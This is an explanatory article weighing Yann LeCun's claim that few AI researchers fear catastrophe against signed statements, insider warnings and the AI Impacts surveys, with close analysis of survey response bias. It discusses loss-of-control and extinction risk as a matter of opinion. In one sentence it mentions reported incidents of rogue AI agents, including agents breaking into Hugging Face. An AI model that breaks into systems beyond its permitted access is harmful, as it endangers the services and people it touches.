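# Are AI Researchers Who Fear a Catastrophe a Small Minority? Yann LeCun's Claim and the Survey Evidence

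## What did LeCun claim, and what would show it to be true or false?

AI researchers disagree about whether their technology could one day destroy humanity, and about how many of them think it could. Since 2023 Yann LeCun, one of the best-known scientists in the field, has said that few researchers fear a catastrophe and that most of their colleagues disagree with them. His critics answer this minority claim with the CAIS Statement, a one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 with researchers' signatures. They also cite the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The dispute is about how many researchers fear a catastrophe, and settling it would not show whether they are right.

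The catastrophe in question is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The risk of such a catastrophe is usually called existential risk.

LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to create its AI research division, as he told the US Senate's intelligence committee (LeCun, 2023). He later became Meta's chief AI scientist, and he now chairs AMI Labs. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes AMI Labs as a Paris company building world models for industry, which are AI systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI, and Bengio, a professor at the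 University of Montreal, began warning about them the same spring. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

LeCun gave two technical reasons in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*: engineers can hard-wire objectives and guardrails into future systems, and intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. TechSpot reported in 2024 that he also thinks today's language models lack the memory, reasoning, planning and grasp of the physical world that a dangerous system would need.

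### LeCun's statements, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023 LeCun called it a "simple fact" that the people "terrified of AGI are rarely the people who actually build AI models". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work.) A user named jai on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the line in a rebuttal and accused LeCun of misrepresenting the field. In early May LeCun wrote on Twitter that "almost everyone thinks making superhuman AI safe is eminently doable", and that almost no one expected that doing it imperfectly would doom humanity.

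That spring he also made a bad guess about the views of Hinton and Bengio. In a Facebook exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, LeCun wrote that neither Hinton nor Bengio thought AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. A reader copied the exchange into the comments on Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023). Perhaps both men were changing their minds quickly. Even so, if LeCun could misjudge the two colleagues he had shared a prize with, his impression of what thousands of other researchers believe is weak evidence.

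In June, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). But he told TIME that "a lot of the AI researchers themselves" cannot imagine how to make superintelligent systems safe, and gave Hinton and Bengio as examples. Researchers who cannot imagine a solution do not necessarily expect doom, but "a lot" seems inconsistent with "almost everyone thinks" it can be done.

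LeCun stated the minority claim most fully in an October 2023 Facebook post, which he repeated on X. He called on the "heretofore silent majority of AI scientists and engineers" to speak up. He described this majority as those who "do not believe in AI extinction scenarios" or who believe that people have agency over whether AI turns out capable and safe. The Second group, in his description, also sees open-source platforms, whose models anyone may download and modify, as the best way to make AI capable and safe. Around the same time, he wrote that the "vast majority" of AI scientists and engineers shared his opinion of the debate.

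The post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. Bengio replied to each condition. He wrote that the issue was prudence, not belief in particular scenarios. Nobody had given him a credible argument that people would be safe with powerful AI whose aims differ from theirs, he said, and nobody yet knew how to design AI without that problem. He agreed that people have agency, but said that investment in AI capabilities was 50 to 100 times investment in safety and governance. He compared open-sourcing future systems to giving dangerous weapons to everyone. LeCun answered that much money was already being spent on making AI safe and reliable, and that engineers should design for safety instead of imagining catastrophes.

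Bengio did not dispute the headcount in any of his three points. Elsewhere, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote of "pronounced disagreements among top AI researchers" over existential risk, which does not amount to claiming that most of them agree with him.

In a post on 29 October that DailyAI reproduced, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, asked LeCun for arguments and listed scientists and company heads whose case for existential risk, he wrote, nobody could refute "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied the same day that the lobbyists were Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition against open research. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak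 AI future*, he also argued that most of the academic community supports open AI research, with Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as notable exceptions. Such a majority would not by itself show that most researchers are unworried, because a researcher can want open research and still fear a catastrophe.

His harshest wording comes from a post called "The Doomer's Delusion", which Muffett reproduced without a date in *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. In it, LeCun portrays the "doomers" as boasting that most prominent scientists agree with them, "even though said scientists are an infinitesimal minority in the AI community". Taken literally, this is close to trivial, since prominent scientists are a tiny part of any field, but he presumably meant that hardly anybody in AI shares the fear. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating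 a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* describes another post, in which he spoke of a "relatively small number of radicals" with rich and frightened donors. Those radicals seem to be activists who want to restrict AI, so the remark is hard to read as a claim about how many researchers share the fear.

By 2026 he was talking more about the danger itself and the people who warn of it. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that at the VivaTech fair in Paris he saw "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few can control AI. He told Forlini in an interview of 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He said many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement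 that tries to do the most good with given resources and part of which funds work on AI risk. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The reports of these appearances quote no number or share from him, so his only quantities are still the words "rarely", "almost no one", "majority" and "infinitesimal" from his earlier posts.

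### The count, the builders and the motives

LeCun tends to run several claims together, and evidence for one of them need not help the others.

The remark about who builds AI models concerns which researchers worry. The overall share who worry can't settle it, because worry could be more common among professors than among company engineers, or the reverse. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods that the builders use, although "rarely" allows for two exceptions. LeCun's own later words are stronger evidence against the claim. He told Forlini that effective altruists working inside AI labs suffer from "paranoia", and AI labs are the obvious place to look for people who build AI. A few weeks earlier, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had written that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson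 Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses that prospect as fantasy but accepts that Coxon can probably testify to what may be common thinking at the two companies, though "presumably not universal". Coxon's testimony alone cannot establish how common the belief is.

The motives of people who warn of extinction have even less bearing on how many researchers worry about it. If every executive who gives such warnings did so to hobble competitors, the number of researchers who privately worry would be the same. Public statements would be a less trustworthy guide to private belief, though, which is a reason to prefer anonymous answers. LeCun has never accused all of them of insincerity. In late October 2023 he wrote that some tech leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk" but wrong, as VentureBeat reported. The suspicion about motives also applies to LeCun, who told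 TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

### Who belongs to the silent majority?

In LeCun's October 2023 post, the majority includes any researcher who either doesn't believe in extinction scenarios or both believes in human agency and favours open source. This reading follows the usual rule of logic that "and" binds more tightly than "or".

A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance, think that engineers can nevertheless make AI safe, and like open-source models. She would belong to LeCun's majority, but a pollster who set the threshold for worry at 5% would also count her as worried. If enough researchers were like her, both sides could claim most of the field on the basis of the same opinions.

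Bengio, who was arguing against LeCun, comes close to qualifying for LeCun's majority. He granted the point about agency in his reply, and he falls outside the majority only because he has doubts about open source.

LeCun was writing informally, in a Facebook post, and may have meant that most researchers hold all of these views together. That would be a much stronger claim, and a survey question about extinction alone could not confirm it. "Believe" is also ambiguous. Someone who gives rain a 10% chance does not believe that it will rain, but may still take an umbrella. Bengio made much the same point about prudence.

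### How to test the claim

Checking the minority claim requires deciding whose views to count. LeCun has spoken of AI scientists and engineers, the AI community, academics and the people who build models. "All AI researchers" fits his words best, but no one keeps a list of them. People who publish at the large machine-learning conferences are easier to find, and they are the group AI Impacts contacts for its surveys, but this group leaves out engineers who never publish. The staff of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are closest to "the people who actually build AI models". But they chose their employers, and fear of AI may have drawn some people to a lab that talks about safety and kept others out of the industry. Applying a result from one of these groups to another requires further evidence.

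Next comes the meaning of "worried". Three thresholds are useful, and they can give very different counts:

- thinking a catastrophe more likely than not;
- giving it at least a 5% chance, or, more strictly, at least 10%;
- ranking it among one's main concerns about AI.

Hinton, one of the most famous worriers in the field, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, according to 董 in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*. If that is roughly his own estimate, he meets the 10% threshold but not the more-likely-than-not one, at least for that decade. Ranking is different again, because it depends on what else a person fears. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, told an interviewer in 2023 that existential risk distracts public policy from "much more tangible and immediate" dangers such as misinformation, DailyAI reported. Someone could hold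 that view about priorities while giving extinction a 1% or a 10% chance. Views on policy don't translate neatly into any of the three measures either. More than half of the researchers in a survey that Sandle described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) favour slowing or stopping frontier AI, but a person might want that because of jobs or cyberattacks.

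"Minority" also needs a number. If 30% of researchers meet a given threshold for fearing a catastrophe, LeCun is right that most do not, but badly wrong to say "infinitesimal" and "almost no one".

Surveys that ask for a probability usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the average is about 15% because one answer is much higher than the rest. If "worried" means giving at least 5%, three of the five are worried. If it means at least 10%, two are, and only one thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. Whether the worried researchers are a majority therefore depends on the threshold. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, but it doesn't show how many gave much higher answers.

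Last, the result depends on who is in the sample. The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who took it. A low rate biases the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. This is called non-response bias, and surveying more people in the same way would not fix it. Researchers who worry about AI may be more eager to answer questions about its future, and those who find the subject silly may delete the invitation. The bias could also run the other way if worried researchers are busier or distrust the survey.

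If a fraction *r* of the researchers invited to a survey reply, and a fraction *w* of those who reply are worried, then the worried share of everyone invited is between *rw* and *rw* + (1 − *r*). Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited, 200 reply, and 100 of those are worried. The true share could be anything from 10% to 90%. The ends of that range are far-fetched, since they require the other 800 to be unanimous. But for the true share to be as low as 20%, only one in eight of the 800 could be worried, compared with one in two of those who replied. A gap that large is possible, but anyone who uses it to defend the minority claim should have some evidence for it.

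## What do the CAIS Statement and later public warnings show?

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence CAIS Statement on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the introduction to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the Center wanted everyone to know that a growing number of experts take them seriously.

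The CAIS Statement contains no probability, date or policy, and no account of how AI would cause extinction. Fewer people would probably have signed if it had included any of these. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 1% this century and one who expects extinction by 2030 could both honestly sign it.

### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety's page initially lists about 310 people as "AI Scientists" and about 380 as "Other Notable Figures", with a button to show more. The labels are loose, because the AI scientists include a director of marketing science at Meta but not the chair of computer science at Stanford. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

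Roughly half of the listed AI scientists are professors of some rank, including Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most of the others work for companies. They include Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist, and dozens of researchers and engineers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other notable figures include Sam Altman, Bill Gates, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, is also in this group, which is relevant when reading its surveys.

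Meta's leaders had not signed the statement when the Center issued its press release, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun had not signed. One research scientist at Meta AI did sign.

LeCun's critics cite these names to show that people within the field share the worry. A guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI describes the scientists who warn of extinction as "neither outsiders nor doom mongers". The list is good evidence against LeCun's remark that frightened people are "rarely" the ones who build AI models. Sutskever worked on every version of GPT, and David Silver, another signatory, helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

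Some critics also compare researchers by citations, the number of times other papers refer to their work, and point out that Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever, who all signed, rank above LeCun. The ranking seems to be right. The Center for AI Safety called Hinton and Bengio the two most cited computer scientists, and Sutskever has also ranked ahead of LeCun on Google Scholar, the usual source for citation counts. But the totals overlap, because a paper's citations count in full for each coauthor. A famous 2012 paper on image recognition counts for both Hinton and Sutskever, and a 2015 review of deep learning counts for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

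More importantly, citations measure influence, while the minority claim is about how many researchers fear a catastrophe. The opinions of four very famous people are a poor guide to those of thousands. Anyone who treats citations as a sign of authority should also give some weight to LeCun, who has more citations than nearly everyone on the list.

### What a signature can show

The Center published the names of people who signed but not the number who saw the statement and declined, so nobody can calculate a share from the list. Suppose the world has 30,000 publishing AI researchers. The 310 would then be about 1% of them, but this would not show that the share who worry is infinitesimal, because the other 99% would include people who never heard of the statement, people who dislike open letters, and people who share the worry but found the comparison with nuclear war overblown. The list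 gives a rough minimum for the number of researchers who take the risk seriously, but no maximum.

Even the minimum is uncertain, because people read the sentence differently. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, later wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction". Lila Ibrahim, another signatory and now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, a computer scientist who signed while at Cambridge, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

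So a signature does not show that someone meets a 5% or 10% threshold. It comes closest to the third measure of worry, ranking the risk among one's main concerns, because the statement is about priorities. A signer could also belong to LeCun's silent majority, which can include people who are worried but support open source. Emad Mostaque signed while running Stability AI, a company best known for releasing open models.

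The list of signatories shows that the worry is respectable. By mid-2023, a young researcher who voiced it could point to three Turing Award winners and the heads of three leading laboratories. The fear is therefore hard to dismiss as a fringe view, but it could still be uncommon among researchers.

### Do the signatories have something to sell?

Company heads gain if investors believe their products are immensely powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established firms. LeCun has made a similar charge about lobbying.

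The usual reply, that many signatories have no AI company to promote, is a good one for the CAIS Statement. More than 150 of the AI scientists who signed are professors, including Bengio, Russell and Hinton, who had just left Google. A few of the professors also hold company posts, such as Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic, and academics have other interests, such as grants from donors who care about AI risk. But it would be very cynical to explain the whole academic half of the list this way. Commercial interests also don't always lead companies to raise the alarm, since Meta was building AI too and its leaders did not sign.

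### Later statements

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that would outdo people at nearly all mental work. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures asked for a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Fortune (2025) quoted Bengio as saying that scientists must first work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

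This statement asks for much more than the CAIS Statement, so signing it takes more commitment. But a signature is weaker evidence that the signer fears extinction, because the statement also cites economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties. A researcher might fear extinction and still oppose the ban as unworkable.

A third list comes from inside the companies. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The list had 1,134 names when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied it that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026): 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from elsewhere. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI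 and Meta AI. The list had 1,324 names by the time Willison (2026) described it.

The signatories include people from the group LeCun said was rarely afraid, along with recruiters and sales staff who work beside them. But wanting the tools to slow down is a mild position, and a person could hold it without thinking extinction at all likely. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the petition was not a protest against management.

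Nearly half of the list's signatories came from Anthropic, which is far smaller than Google, so the list may not represent the industry as a whole. Either concern or willingness to sign varies a great deal between employers. The list also includes 267 people who signed anonymously, so some employees evidently hold views that they will not put their names to, and lists that require a name will miss them.

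### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His post drew more than 115 million views within days. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so some readers suspected the post was marketing. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his own equity would have vested, so he had no obvious financial motive.

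Colleagues backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

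Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said their fears were sincere and not marketing. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report under the title *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Klainerman's essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) include other estimates. The table lists these with the two estimates from CAIS signatories above.

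| Person | Chance of extinction | Period or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | "not zero" | none given | Fortune |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | within a decade | Nolan |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | none given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | none given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | none given | Klainerman |
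| David Krueger, formerly of Cambridge | over 50% | unless governments change course | Mattila |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |

An average of these figures would be meaningless. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody intervenes, and he might give a much lower figure overall. Dario Amodei's often-quoted 25% is not in the table because it is his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Still, the figures add to the CAIS Statement by showing that some senior people meet the 10% threshold and a few put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% or higher.

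The September warnings add few new people to the count. Hubinger, Nanda, Hinton, Irving, Krueger and Christiano had all signed the CAIS Statement in 2023, so citing both counts some people twice. Many of the speakers also work on safety, which presumably attracts worried people, though Coxon is closer to what LeCun meant by a builder.

The speakers were also self-selected. An Anthropic engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% would have had little reason to post about it that week, and Palisade would have been unlikely to include them in a film about the dangers. Coxon and Marks made claims about their colleagues in general, but these are impressions, like LeCun's claim about a silent majority. They are better placed than LeCun to judge opinion inside Anthropic, but not in universities. Coxon also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which suggests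 that the fear is weaker there than at Anthropic.

Others publicly disagreed. LeCun said that any probability is a wild guess but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, calls fears of extinction "widely exaggerated". He argues that existing systems improve themselves only within frameworks that people designed, and that nobody has explained how such a process could keep producing new concepts at an accelerating pace. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists covering the warnings assumed the people making the technology must know best, and argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

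Neither Klainerman nor Ball is an AI researcher, so their dissent doesn't add to LeCun's side of the count. They are also arguing about whether the fear is justified, and neither says it is rare among researchers. Ball's account may even count against LeCun's claim that only a small minority share the fear. He accuses the technology companies of cultivating a myth about brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and of implying that AI is dangerous because such genius produced it. He writes that the companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If people in the industry fear extinction partly because they overestimate their own powers, their fear is weaker evidence of danger, but it could easily be common among them.

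## What did the AI Impacts surveys find, and who answered them?

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey of a known mailing list produces a percentage. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions each time.

### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in October 2025. In summer 2022 AI Impacts invited 4,271 people, a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17%.

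In October 2023, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published the year before in any of six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, three other conferences and a journal). It found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors. About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

AI Impacts took several steps to avoid hearing mainly from people who worry about AI. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts first offered $50 to one small test group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone, which gave people who find the subject dull a reason to answer. It also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

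To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. It also wrote several versions of some questions and assigned them at random to see whether the wording changed the answers.

AI Impacts had still not published the results of its 2024 survey in spring 2026. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that they were "coming soon". In March 2026, the creator of a betting market on the results, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend its deadline because they were not yet out. The 2023 answers seem to be the newest available, and AI has progressed rapidly since researchers gave them.

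### The answers

Three versions of one question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the period:

- The general version began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing".
- The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
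- The hundred-year version, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

Everyone also received a question about the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and give probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

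| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The 2023 averages were higher than the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 16.2% on the general version, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports 14.4% on the hundred-year version. The average on the overall-impact question was 9%.

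In 2023, therefore, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher, depending on the question. More than half put it at 5% or higher on each of the four questions, including 58% on overall impact. Far fewer thought catastrophe at least as likely as not. In 2022, 50 of the 559 people who answered the overall-impact question (9%) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher, and 110 put the chance of an extremely good outcome that high.

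Respondents were also more concerned about some other harms than about catastrophe. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh, although more than 30% of respondents gave one of those two ratings to each of the eleven harms.

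Other answers favour LeCun. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of the 671 people asked why others worry about future risks from AI, 55% attributed the worry "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 39% of respondents chose faster progress and 35% chose slower. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

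Of the 68% of respondents who expected more good than bad, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This group makes up about a third of all respondents and more than half of everyone who answered 5% or higher on that question. Many of them could also belong to LeCun's silent majority.

Fear of an extremely bad outcome did not grow between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT came out in between. On the overall-impact question, the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. The change of mailing list probably doesn't explain the drop, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML answered much as the others did.

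### Did only 4% answer?

In late 2022 people began to repeat that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim spread further when the technology critic Tristan Harris made it central to a popular talk, and Max Tegmark repeated it in TIME. In May 2023 Mathias Sundin of the news site Warp News disputed it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. He traced the claim to the control version of the 2022 question, which only 162 people had answered, and 81 of them gave at least 10%. Sundin divided 162 by the 4,271 people invited and reported a response rate of 4%.

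Grace replies in the *FAQ* that AI Impacts showed the question only to a random subset of respondents, so the others did not skip it. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one. Nearly everyone saw some version of the extinction question, and 95% of respondents answered one.

The reply resolves the concern about the 4% figure, because a small group chosen at random gives a less precise result, but not a biased one. With 162 answers, chance could shift a result of 50% by about 8 percentage points either way, so the real figure for the 738 respondents was probably between 42% and 58%. In the 2023 survey, 661 people answered the same question, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%.

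Grace's figures for skipping and dropping out come from 2023, though, while Sundin was writing about 2022. Only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If people left because questions about extinction annoyed them, the 2022 results would be too high, but only by a limited amount. On the overall-impact question, about 268 people, or 48% of those who answered, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if all 179 respondents with no recorded answer would have given less, the share would have been 36%.

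Sundin was right about other things. The people spreading the claim had picked the version of the question about losing control of AI, which had a higher median than the 5% for the general version. That difference is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had wrongly told New York Times readers that over 700 top academics answered the question. And "half of AI researchers" should have been "half of the respondents to one question". Random assignment makes the 162 people who answered that question a fair sample of the 738 respondents, but it doesn't ensure that the 738 represent the 4,271 researchers contacted.

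### The people who did not answer

A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. But a typical response rate does not protect against non-response bias, since other surveys may have it too.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, received an invitation to the survey in 2023 and ignored it. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally doesn't respond when strangers email asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people, who get less email, and people "keen to have their voices heard". Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes, so a surplus of junior respondents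 should not matter much. A surplus of people keen to be heard is a greater concern, because some of them might want to warn about AI.

Mitchell also objected that the six venues include no AI ethics conference, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. This objection is about who was invited, so a higher response rate would not fix the problem. Researchers at those conferences may well care more about present harms than about extinction. But they are few compared with those at the big machine-learning conferences, so adding them would probably change the totals only slightly.

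Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey exaggerates how worried researchers are.

However, few people could have done in 2023 what Dietterich did. In addition to the 2,778 respondents, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Among respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and counting all 492 as unworried would lower that share to about 32%. Most of the invited researchers never opened the survey, so they could base their decision only on the vague invitation, the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys.

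Some of those people may have recognised AI Impacts and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for warning about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Only twelve gave any, and two of them cited consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are far too few to rely on, but if a sixth of all non-respondents stayed away because they reject the whole subject, and the rest think like the respondents, a worried share of 40% would drop to 34%.

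AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of many non-respondents in 2023. Most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate reduced the survey's estimates of those risks. This comparison is reassuring about demographic differences, but it can't detect whether people's views on AI affected their likelihood of answering, because people with the same demographic characteristics can disagree about AI.

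The survey also asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which allows a better check on whether worried researchers skewed the results. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to sound the alarm, so committed worriers did not produce the 5% median.

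They could still have raised the share of people at 10% or more, since people who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities. But only 10.3% of respondents said the subject particularly interested them. Even if all of them had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them would reduce the 38% to 31%. This check is less useful for estimating the effect of missing sceptics, who may have thought hard about extinction, dismissed the risk, and ignored the survey invitation.

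Critics also point to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy, a group that backs effective altruism. Grace answers that money for such work is easy to find and that much of it was spent on paying respondents, which would be a strange expense for somebody who wanted a biased sample. Funders' interests may well influence which questions a survey includes, but they are a poor explanation for the answers, especially as AI Impacts has published the anonymised data for anyone to check.

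### How large would the bias have to be?

Suppose that worried researchers were *k* times as likely to respond as the others. If a share *s* of the respondents is worried, then the true share among everyone invited is

*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

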